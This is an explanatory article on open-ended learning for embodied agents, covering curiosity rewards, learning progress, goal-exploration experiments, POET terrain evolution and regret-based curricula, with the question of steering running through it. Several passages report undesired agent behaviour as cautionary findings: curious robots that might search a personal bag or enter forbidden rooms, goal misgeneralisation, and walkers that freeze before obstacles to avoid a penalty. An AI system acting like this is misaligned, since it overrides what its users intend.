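# Open-ended learning in embodied agents, and whether the behaviour they discover can be steered

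## What is open-ended learning, and what would it mean to steer it?

Open-ended learning is an approach in machine learning and robotics in which new goals, tasks or environments keep appearing, so there is no final task that completes training. Much of the work concerns embodied agents, which perceive and act through a physical or simulated body, so their actions change what they perceive next.

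*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of open-ended learning to a 1969 paper, which argued that a machine could match the unlimited range of human abilities only if it, too, kept learning. Researchers in artificial life later asked what conditions would keep an evolving system producing new forms, and from about 2000 developmental roboticists tried to build machines that accumulate skills as children do. Both lines of research now rely largely on reinforcement learning, where the term has become popular. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine learning papers using it in 2022, but found very few that tried to define it.

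### The learning loop

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a camera-equipped robot arm that sorts fruit into containers on a table. At each time step, the robot receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of its joints) and outputs an action (a command to its motors). The action changes the scene, and the next observation reflects the change. In reinforcement learning, the robot also receives a number called the reward. This is calculated by a reward function, a scoring rule that might give 1 whenever a banana lands in the basket and 0 otherwise.

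The policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, now usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. The return is the total reward over a stretch of behaviour, often with later rewards weighted less. Training adjusts the parameters so that actions that preceded a high return become more likely. An untrained arm waves about and gets no reward until it accidentally knocks a banana into the basket, and learning has to build on such accidents. These accidents take many attempts, and a real arm is slow and breaks things, so much of the training happens in simulation, where a program computes the physics and can run many copies of the robot at once.

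A policy for putting bananas in baskets does one thing. A goal-conditioned policy takes a description of the desired outcome as an extra input. In symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the situation $s$ and the goal $g$, and changing $g$ lets the same network put pears on a plate. Baldassarre and colleagues state the aim of open-ended learning in these terms. They divide the robot's life into an intrinsic phase, in which it explores with no assigned task, and an extrinsic phase, in which it faces tasks sampled from everything a user might ask for in that environment. The best parameters $\theta^*$ are then

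$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s, g, \theta)}\, R(g)\right]$$

where $\tau(g)$ is the distribution of possible goals and $R(g)$ is the total reward on goal $g$. The robot should do well on average over goals it did not know about while it was practising. The difficulty hides in $\tau$. In a small laboratory scene one can list the possible tasks, and in a real kitchen one cannot.

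### Three ways of getting behaviour

An engineer can write a robot's behaviour by hand: find the banana in the image, move the gripper to its coordinates, close it, lift, and release over the basket. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems automated and reserves "autonomous" for systems that decide something for themselves. An automated system may respond differently to different inputs, but it cannot deviate from its rules. Anyone can read those rules, but the engineer has to foresee every situation the robot will meet.

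In reinforcement learning on one fixed task, the designers set the goal and the agent learns how to reach it. The agent may move in ways that surprise them, but its learning has a natural end. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents in a fixed environment, such as an Atari game, that stop finding new strategies once their learning curve flattens.

In open-ended learning, an agent keeps facing new challenges. The agent may generate its own goals, or a program may generate new environments for it, perhaps choosing them by regret (how far the agent falls short of the best possible score). Van Lier and colleagues describe the robot's assignment as a meta-task, which is to learn as much as possible. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes open-ended reinforcement learning as a setting in which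 the designers know the set of possible worlds, but the distribution over the worlds the agent will eventually face is unknown or does not exist, so there is no predefined final objective.

Open-ended learning still depends on a designer. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that even in the best-known open-ended systems, an engineered signal or generator defines what counts as progress, whether that is prediction error, novelty or reward. The designer specifies the mechanism that produces goals and scores them rather than the behaviour itself, so anyone who hopes to steer such a system has to work largely through that mechanism.

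### Three definitions of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a sequence of "artifacts", which for the robot could be successive versions of its policy. The observer tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The sequence is novel if

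$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if a bigger surprise always lies ahead, and if any given surprise would have been smaller had the observer watched for longer beforehand. Because no one watches forever, Hughes and colleagues also allow for finite open-endedness. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. They call it open-ended with a horizon of roughly one month of training, because its behaviour showed little novelty after that.

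Sigaud and colleagues give a weaker definition. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later generate something that this observer considers new. A goal-conditioned learning problem is then open-ended if its goals come from such a process. They acknowledge that this definition is broad enough to include asking an agent to count to ever larger numbers, or to travel at ever higher speeds that approach its physical maximum. One way to narrow it is to choose a more demanding observer. Another is to require that the process generate new *kinds* of goal. For example, a robot whose goals all concerned where the fruit is might later form goals about which fruits belong together. They also concede that the definition doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

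Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, press on the same weakness and extend the complaint to Hughes and colleagues: an agent could go on producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. Their own measure is the bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$, the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn $\rho$ on average:

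$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of action $A$. The mutual information $I(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice of action reflects those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first $T$ steps, grows at least in proportion to $T$.

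Their worked example is an infinite row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, sampled from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so only about one in six increases the reward. Each round, the agent turns on a finite set of switches and sees a noisy total. To earn more, it must find more good switches, and finding each one requires information. An agent that looks only at the first hundred switches eventually has nothing left to learn. With Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random draw from the current estimate of the unknowns, expected reward falls without limit as the number of switches under consideration grows. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a version of Thompson sampling that considers more switches over time, on a suitable schedule, achieves open-ended learning. Having infinitely many options is not enough by itself, because if the options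 are separate and their values are independent and identically distributed, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than $\log T$.

A robot watching television static shows how the definitions differ. Hughes and colleagues use this example themselves and exclude two versions of it. If the static always comes from the same distribution, the observer soon learns that distribution and novelty ends. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new distributions, novelty continues, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. Under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, the answer depends on the observer. One who compares pictures pixel by pixel will see new ones for longer than any experiment could last, although a digital screen would eventually run out. If the robot adopts each picture as a goal to reproduce, that observer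 could call it an open-ended learner for all practical purposes, even if it never reproduces one. A person who sees only "static again" would disagree. For Zhu and Van Roy, watching static is not open-ended learning, whoever the observer is, because no picture helps the robot choose a better-rewarded action.

The strict 2026 definition requires a reward function fixed in advance, but a good part of the field exists because nobody could write one that covers everything worth learning. A robot that invents ever more intricate fruit towers, each building on the last, could be open-ended to a human observer but not under this definition if the reward function only rewards sorting fruit. The proofs also cover only bandit problems, in which an action doesn't affect the next situation, and that rules out nearly everything a robot does. For embodied agents, the observer-based definition of Hughes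 and colleagues is probably the most usable for now, as long as one states who the observer is. However, their observer may only watch, while steering requires intervening.

### Discovery and imitation

Discovered behaviour is behaviour found by search that no designer wrote down or demonstrated. If a robot arm knocks a banana into a basket by accident and training refines that movement into a reliable sweep, the sweep is discovered. If an engineer guides the arm through the motion and the policy learns to reproduce the recording, the sweep is imitated. Because the definition depends on where the behaviour came from, a grasp that people already use still counts as discovered if the robot found it by search.

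A person has seen a demonstrated behaviour before the robot performs it, but people first see a discovered behaviour afterwards, if at all. Van Lier and colleagues similarly argue that when a robot learns in an open-ended way for an applied purpose, the purpose limits the contexts in which it operates, but designers still cannot fully anticipate what it will learn, which makes it harder to identify risks and design safeguards.

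Many current systems mix the two. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent teachable if other agents can influence how it generates its own goals, through demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback. Human influence can also be less direct. Hughes and colleagues cite Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that gets its curriculum from a large language model and stores verified skills in a library for reuse. Nobody demonstrates those skills to Voyager, but the language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including human ideas about what is worth trying. We therefore need to ask separately whether an agent discovered the task and whether it discovered the way of doing it.

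### What steering would mean

A useful starting point comes from outside robotics. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, studied image and language models and split a user's disappointment into two parts:

$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r)))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

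$r^*_X$ is the value to the user of the best conceivable output, $r^*_{S_m}$ is the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r(h(m,r))$ is the value of the output the user actually gets. To isolate the gap between the last two, an experiment showed people an image that a model had generated, so the model could certainly produce it, and gave them five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. Annotators rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

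That study did not involve robots, but its distinction also applies to them if we replace "images" with "skills". High steerability alone is not enough, since a machine with only one behaviour is perfectly steerable and nearly useless. Steerability also needs a broader definition for an agent that is still learning in a changing world than for a finished image model. Here it means how reliably people can get the outcome they specify, which we can divide into three questions.

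Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a robot driven only by curiosity may spend its time on whatever produces surprising effects, which could include searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects or entering a forbidden room. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) describes one way for people to influence what the robot learns. The user states a purpose aloud, a language model identifies the relevant objects in the scene, and the robot favours those objects as it explores, though it must still learn how to handle them. Hughes and colleagues considered it an open problem whether people can direct this kind of exploration while keeping it open-ended.

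Steering can mean calling up behaviour the agent has already learned. With a goal-conditioned policy, people do this by setting the goal input. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish the behavioural goal, which is given to the policy, from the achieved goal, which the resulting behaviour fulfils. A request fails when the two differ. For example, a robot may have put pears on plates a thousand times during practice, yet there may be no input that reliably makes it do so again.

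Steering also has to hold when circumstances change. The purpose "fruit sorted into different containers" means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one room, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. Baldassarre and colleagues require the robot's internal version of the purpose to specify the same target state as the user's in every such setting. If bananas were the only yellow things on the training table, the robot may have learned to put yellow things in the basket, and it would still have carried out every request in that room correctly. This error, known as goal misgeneralisation, would go unnoticed until the robot put another yellow fruit, such as a lemon, in with the bananas.

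## How does an agent choose what to practise when nobody sets it a task?

An agent with no assigned task still needs a training signal. Intrinsic motivation provides one that the agent computes from its own learning or experience, and the simplest form rewards surprise. Suppose nobody gives the fruit-sorting arm any instructions. Alongside its policy, the arm trains a second network, a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The arm acts, compares the prediction with what its camera and joints register, and receives a reward that grows with the error. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, write this reward as

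$$r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \tanh\!\left(\eta\,\lVert f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2\right)$$

where $f$ is the world model, $s_{t+1}$ is what actually happened, $\eta$ is a scaling constant and the tanh function keeps the reward below 1. The world model trains on the same experience, so a repeated event earns less and less. The policy then shifts towards actions whose results the model still predicts badly.

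### The noise trap and learning progress

Rewarding an agent for prediction error works as long as the agent can eventually learn to predict whatever surprises it. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) describe a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and of the wall. The error stays high, so the reward does too, and the robot keeps crashing. A robot with a camera would keep watching television static for the same reason.

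Oudeyer and colleagues reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. For an activity $k$, learning progress is

$$LP_k(t) = \bar e_k(t-\tau) - \bar e_k(t)$$

where $\bar e_k(t)$ is the average error over recent attempts at that activity and $\tau$ is how far back the comparison reaches. They typically averaged over about 25 attempts and looked back 15.

Suppose the arm has three things it could do:

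| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving its empty gripper (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static (pure noise) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pushing a banana (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

An agent rewarded for error chooses the static, which has the largest current error (0.50), while an agent rewarded for learning progress chooses the banana, the only activity on which it is improving. Most systems also choose at random some of the time, because an activity that shows no progress now may become learnable later. If the arm picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to progress, it makes about 87% of its attempts on the banana and about 7% on each of the others. Once the banana error levels off, learning progress on it drops to zero and the arm is free to practise something else.

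The averages being compared must come from the same kind of situation. If the arm tracked only its overall error, switching from the static to its empty gripper would lower that error from 0.50 to 0.02. The drop would count as progress of 0.48, three times the real progress on the banana, although the arm had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had their system divide the space of situations and actions into regions as it gained experience, with a separate predictor and error record for each region.

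They first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that predicted its distance to a toy. The robot could emit sounds in three frequency bands. One made the toy move randomly, another made it jump to the robot, and the third made it stay still, so that the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, whose effect was easy to predict. It then moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and rarely made the ones that set off random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. A version that always chose the action with the largest expected error spent its time in situations where it learned little.

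Groth and colleagues point out that learning progress is much harder to implement than prediction error, because the agent must measure how its own model is improving. Other researchers train several world models and reward the agent where the models' predictions differ. Models that have all been trained on enough static tend to make the same average prediction, so the agent stops getting rewarded for static even though it remains unpredictable.

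### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with toys it could see, bite or bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash, and crouch to bite. It controlled these movements by setting five continuous numbers. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a tagged object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to learn how its movements changed these readings. At the start it had not yet learned, for instance, that bashing a toy registers only if its head is facing the toy.

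In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the AIBO began with random actions that rarely hit anything. It then went through these periods:

1. It mostly looked around.
2. It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy it could bite.
3. It bashed in all directions, again without aiming.
4. It moved its gaze around one object, which came in and out of view.
5. It bit the biteable toy, often successfully, in two separate periods.
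6. It bashed the toy that could swing, often successfully.

The order roughly follows the number of parameters each action involves: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the robot for biting a toy.

Each run on the real robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran the learning system 200 times in that model. In 34% of runs, they found the full sequence they were looking for, in which a looking phase came first and unaimed biting and bashing each preceded the aimed version. The simulated robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every run and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78%. For the AIBO, their comparison with random behaviour is qualitative. Random choice would keep the frequency of each action roughly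 constant, while these runs show distinct peaks.

The experiment is good evidence that a single general signal can produce an ordered series of activities, but weaker evidence of open-ended learning, because three binary sensors leave little to discover. Much of the outcome also depended on the choice of sensors. Without a bite sensor, the robot could not have made progress at biting, so it would have had no reason to return to the biteable toy.

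### Comparisons with children and adults

Oudeyer and colleagues compare the variation between runs to infant development, in which some babies crawl before they can sit and others sit first. Their theory also draws on earlier work in psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, Daniel Berlyne proposed that situations of intermediate novelty are the most rewarding, and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi later argued that people enjoy challenges just above their current skill. Learning progress is a version of these ideas that a program can calculate, but the similar sequence of stages in agents and babies doesn't prove that babies calculate it too.

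More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people could move freely between learning activities. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) cites four of these, Ten and colleagues (2021) and three later studies, as confirmation that humans monitor their own learning progress and use it to decide what to pursue. These studies support learning progress as one of the signals behind human curiosity, but they do not rule out others, such as novelty or the pleasure of doing something one is already good at.

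### Useful behaviour that disappears

Curiosity can lead an agent to learn a skill and then lose it. Groth and colleagues used a system called SelMo to train two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, with only the prediction-error reward described above. One, a robot arm, started by pushing two cubes around a bin with sloping sides. It found that pushing them up the slopes made them easier to pick up, and after about 25,000 episodes it could lift a cube without using the slopes. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace, balanced them on their edges and corners, and began to move both at once.

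The other, a humanoid with 20 joints, spent about 2,000 episodes learning to stay upright. Episodes ended early if it was about to fall, and longer episodes offered more reward. After nearly 40,000 episodes, it balanced on one foot, using its arms as counterweights. It learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to discover how to sit down. It later returned to walking, with quicker turns and safe backward leaps.

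Neither robot kept all these skills. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Groth and colleagues explain that as the arm keeps lifting the red cube, the world model learns to predict the lift and the reward for it shrinks. Training then changes the policy to earn reward elsewhere, and the new behaviour overwrites the old one because the same network produces both. The noise trap was less likely here because the robots received exact positions and velocities from a simulator and the scene contained nothing like a television.

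To test whether the lost behaviours were useful, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five randomly chosen copies as fixed helper skills. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less than later ones. With copies from episodes 10,000 to 20,000 or 20,000 to 30,000, the new policy learned about as quickly as a strong baseline that received extra hand-written rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

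Keeping old behaviours therefore replaced some hand-written guidance, at least on this one task. However, the learning curves begin after the curiosity run ends, so they leave out the thousands of episodes that produced the copies. Groth and colleagues also had no automatic way to tell which copies were worth keeping, and they leave this question open. Another line of work rewards an agent for making its skills distinguishable, so that a single network can hold several.

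### Practising goals instead of predictions

A robot can learn to predict what happens when it knocks a ball without learning to send the ball anywhere in particular. In goal exploration, the agent sets itself an outcome, tries to produce it and measures progress by how much closer it gets. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, score an attempt $\tau$ at a goal $g$ as

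$$f_g(\tau) = -\lVert \varphi(\tau) - g\rVert$$

where $\varphi(\tau)$ describes what happened to an object, such as the path it took. The score is highest when the outcome matches the goal. The agent can also score an old attempt against a new goal. If it tries to push a ball to the right and pushes it left, the attempt fails, but the agent stores the movement and can use it the next time it wants the ball on the left. Because the memory keeps past movements, learning about one object doesn't erase what the robot knows about another.

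The physical set-up appears in more detail in an earlier version of the paper by Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017). A humanoid torso used one arm with four joints, and 32 numbers specified each five-second movement. Two joysticks stood within reach. The left one only moved. The right one controlled a small toy robot that could hit a tennis ball, and the ball could set off lights and sounds. The scene also contained two objects that moved at random and six that never moved, all beyond the arm's control. The learning system treated the joysticks and the ball as objects of the same kind and had no information about which could serve as tools.

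On each attempt, the robot chose an object, usually favouring those on which it was making progress, and picked a random goal for it. It then recalled the stored movement that came closest to that goal and usually varied it slightly. Forestier and colleagues found that the robot first made progress with its own hand, then usually with the left joystick and then the right. While practising with the joysticks, it discovered the toy robot and the ball. In some runs, it went on to discover the lights and sounds. Progress was zero on the static objects and stayed low on the randomly moving ones.

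Practising with one object made the next easier to find. Random arm movements touched the left joystick 2.9% of the time. Practising with the left joystick led the arm to the right joystick on 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy robot on 23% of attempts, while random movements almost never did.

The researchers compared six ways of choosing what to practise, with between 6 and 23 runs of each. They divided the space of possible final positions for each object into small cells and counted the percentage that the robot reached. The median results were:

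| What the robot practised | Left joystick | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only goals for the ball | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Goals for all objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One object at a time, chosen at random | 18 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One object at a time, chosen mainly by learning progress | 22 | 18 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| One object at a time, in an order set by an expert | 26 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

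Robots that practised only with the ball did no better with it than robots that moved at random. They had no reason to explore the joysticks, which were the only way to reach the ball. Steering an agent by having it practise only the desired outcome can therefore prevent it from ever achieving that outcome.

Most of the improvement in the table came from setting goals for one object at a time, rather than from using learning progress to choose the object. Learning progress clearly helped with the right joystick, but for the toy robot and the ball, the middle halves of the results overlap with those for random choice. Its practical advantage is that it roughly matched an expert's curriculum without needing the expert. The absolute numbers are also modest. The ball's 1.1% is about 110 of 10,000 cells, and reaching a cell once does not show that the robot can send the ball there on request.

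Forestier and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated Minecraft task, in which the agent needed a pickaxe to break blocks before it could reach a cart. Random policies never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Agents guided by learning progress usually moved it within 40,000, but in later tests on specific cart positions, their advantage over agents that chose objects at random was too small to rule out chance.

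### Agents that invent their own goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it represents, invents, selects and pursues its own goals. The joystick robot is only partly autotelic. It invented target paths for objects, but engineers had listed the objects and decided how to measure them. It could set itself the goal of moving the ball to a new place, but not of hiding it.

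Language gives an agent a wider range of goals. A sentence such as "put the fruit away" covers many arrangements of a table, while a set of coordinates describes one. An agent that understands "grow the plant" and "grasp the lion" can also recombine the words to form the goal "grow the lion" before it has seen that happen. Because related goals have related descriptions, practice at one can inform the agent's expectations about another.

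Words combine much more freely than objects do, so many of the goals an agent can name are impossible. The agent could use learning progress to avoid these, but it would need to know how well it does on each goal now and how well it did recently. Testing every goal repeatedly is impractical when there are thousands of them. If the agent relies only on goals it happens to practise, it may not attempt any one of them often enough to see a trend. Earlier systems dealt with this by having experts sort similar goals into groups.

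Gaven and colleagues address the problem in MAGELLAN by training a language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal from its description. The system keeps earlier versions of this predictor and estimates progress as

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \left|C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\right|$$

where $C_{\theta_t}(g)$ is the predicted chance of success on goal $g$ now and $C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)$ is the prediction of the version from $N$ updates earlier. The absolute value means that a goal also attracts practice when the agent is getting worse at it, which gives the agent a way to notice forgetting. When the agent succeeds at one goal, the update also changes the predictions for goals with similar meanings.

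They tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where an agent can grasp objects, grow plants with water, and use food to raise herbivores and then carnivores. They gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. Over 500,000 episodes, an agent choosing goals uniformly at random would attempt each one about 20 times. That amounts to about 400,000 episodes on impossible goals, 80,000 on simple grasping and only 500 on growing carnivores.

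Among the methods that weren't given expert-made groups, only MAGELLAN produced an agent that succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. A method that received the right groups from experts, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster than MAGELLAN. On goals held out of training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an average error of 0.30.

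The result shows that a language model can replace much of the expert's sorting. But MAGELLAN's agent chose goals only from a supplied list, and its world had no physics and allowed only eight actions. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

A 2026 experiment at MIT used no calculated signal. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers connected a coding assistant based on a large language model to a body on a simulated island and told it to be curious, without giving it a task. Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. They stacked blocks, climbed hills, laid out patterns and improvised bowling. They saved what they learned in text files, while the language model stayed unchanged.

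When the researchers later set four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower, the experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique hurt performance on the task that needed it, while deleting one false belief from the notes improved performance. The agents started out identical, but their interests varied widely. One spent most of its 30 hours arranging shapes on the ground and never stepped onto a raised platform. As with Voyager, some of these ideas probably came from human writing, so the variety is only weak evidence that the agents invented goals from scratch.

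### Why the robot experiments are small

Of the experiments described here, only the AIBO and the joystick robot involved physical machines, and neither had much to explore. Time is a large part of the reason. The joystick robot's runs lasted about 20,000 movements of five seconds each, or roughly 28 hours, not counting any pauses. SelMo's simulated arm trained for 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds, which would take a real arm 23 days without a break, and comparing several methods would take several times as long. Computing power was less of an obstacle for the joystick robot, whose learning system Forestier and colleagues ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.

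Both physical set-ups also reset themselves. The AIBO's toys stopped swinging before its next action, and the tennis ball rolled back towards the middle of a sloping arena. A robot arm practising with fruit in a kitchen would soon knock most of it onto the floor, and someone would have to pick it up before the arm could continue learning.

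## How can the training environment keep pace with the agent?

A robot that sets its own goals can still run out of things to learn. If the fruit-sorting arm practised for years at the same table, its learning progress would eventually fall to zero on everything within reach. Agents in a fixed simulator stall in the same way. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that what they learn often fits their training environments too closely to work elsewhere.

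The training signal limits which tasks an agent can learn from. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, the signal provides no basis for favouring one action over another.

The simplest approach is domain randomisation, which trains the agent on randomly generated levels. A level is one configuration of an adjustable environment, such as a maze layout. Random generation adds variety, but it doesn't adapt to what the agent can already do. Jiang adds that useful levels can become rarer as the number of adjustable features grows. For example, blocks scattered over a grid seldom form corridors, so the agent rarely encounters anything like a maze.

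### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved the terrains alongside the agents. The agents were simulated two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, with motors at the hips and knees and ten sensors that measured distances to the terrain. A walker earned points for moving forward, lost a few for tilting its body and for effort, and lost 100 if it fell. A terrain counted as solved when the walker reached the far end with at least 230 points.

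A short list of numbers described each terrain: the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET began with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeated four operations:

1. It created new terrains by making small random changes to the numbers of existing ones. Only terrains whose own walker scored at least 200 could have offspring.
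2. It tried the parent terrain's walker on each new terrain and discarded the terrain if the score was below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favoured those least like earlier terrains.
3. It trained each walker on its own terrain, by testing 512 slightly altered copies of its neural network and shifting the network towards the better-scoring copies.
4. Every so often, it tested the walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor did better than the resident, a copy of the visitor took over.

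Transfer let what a walker learned on one terrain improve results on another. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET copied it to a new terrain with small stumps, where it often stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat ground, where further training raised its score to 349. With the same amount of computation, the original crouching walker reached only 309. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfer, it solved no terrain in their hardest category.

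The researchers then tested whether a walker could learn these terrains without POET. They trained new walkers directly on three terrains that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. The best scores from five attempts on each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a terrain. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling.

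A hand-made curriculum did somewhat better. It started each walker on flat ground and made the obstacles harder, one step closer to the target terrain each time the walker scored 200. This often worked on the easiest of three categories of POET's terrains but failed on the other two. In the hardest category, the values for stumps, gaps and roughness were at least 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those in a standard benchmark.

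The comparison favours POET because the targets all came from terrains it had already solved. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET used along each target's own line of descent, excluding branches that did not lead to the target. The result is still good evidence that the obvious route to a hard skill can fail where a roundabout one succeeds. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular terrain picked in advance.

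### When the supply of terrains runs out

POET's list of numbers could describe only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that outputs the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Mutations could add nodes and connections to this network, so the landscapes could become steadily more complex.

Enhanced POET had no list of numbers to compare, so it measured the difference between two terrains by how differently the walkers ranked on them. It tested all current and archived walkers on each terrain, converted their scores to ranks and measured the distance between the rankings. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and might come last there, but it might come first among high stumps. A terrain on which the walkers rank in a new order probably poses a new kind of problem. The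 calculation doesn't refer to stumps or gaps, so it could also work in environments unlike this one. On the original terrains, it took about 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same diversity and difficulty.

The Enhanced POET paper tracks progress by counting the new terrains that were neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost steadily for all 60,000 iterations, although each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

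They also repeated the earlier comparison on 15 terrains from five runs, adding a second reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct training and a new curriculum, which gradually turned flat ground into the target terrain, solved some of the terrains created early in the runs. Both did much worse than POET on terrains from the middle and end.

Wang and colleagues expect even this richer world to run out of new challenges eventually, because there are only so many obstacle courses a walker can cross. The walker's own network may impose an earlier limit, since a growing environment is of little use to an agent with no room for new skills. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, found that Enhanced POET slowed after about 13,000 iterations when its walkers had two layers of 40 nodes each. Their best version, which let the walkers' networks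 grow, continued at a steady rate. They ran each method only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Choosing levels by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walker and one scoring rule. Regret offers a more general way to decide which levels are worth practising. For a policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, it is

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi)$$

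where $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return on that level and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible policy for it. Take three mazes in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that selects the level with the lowest return will keep selecting the walled-off goal, because no amount of training can raise the agent's return there. If the program selects by regret instead, it picks the winding maze until the agent has mastered it. The agent's regret on that maze then falls to zero, and the program selects another level.

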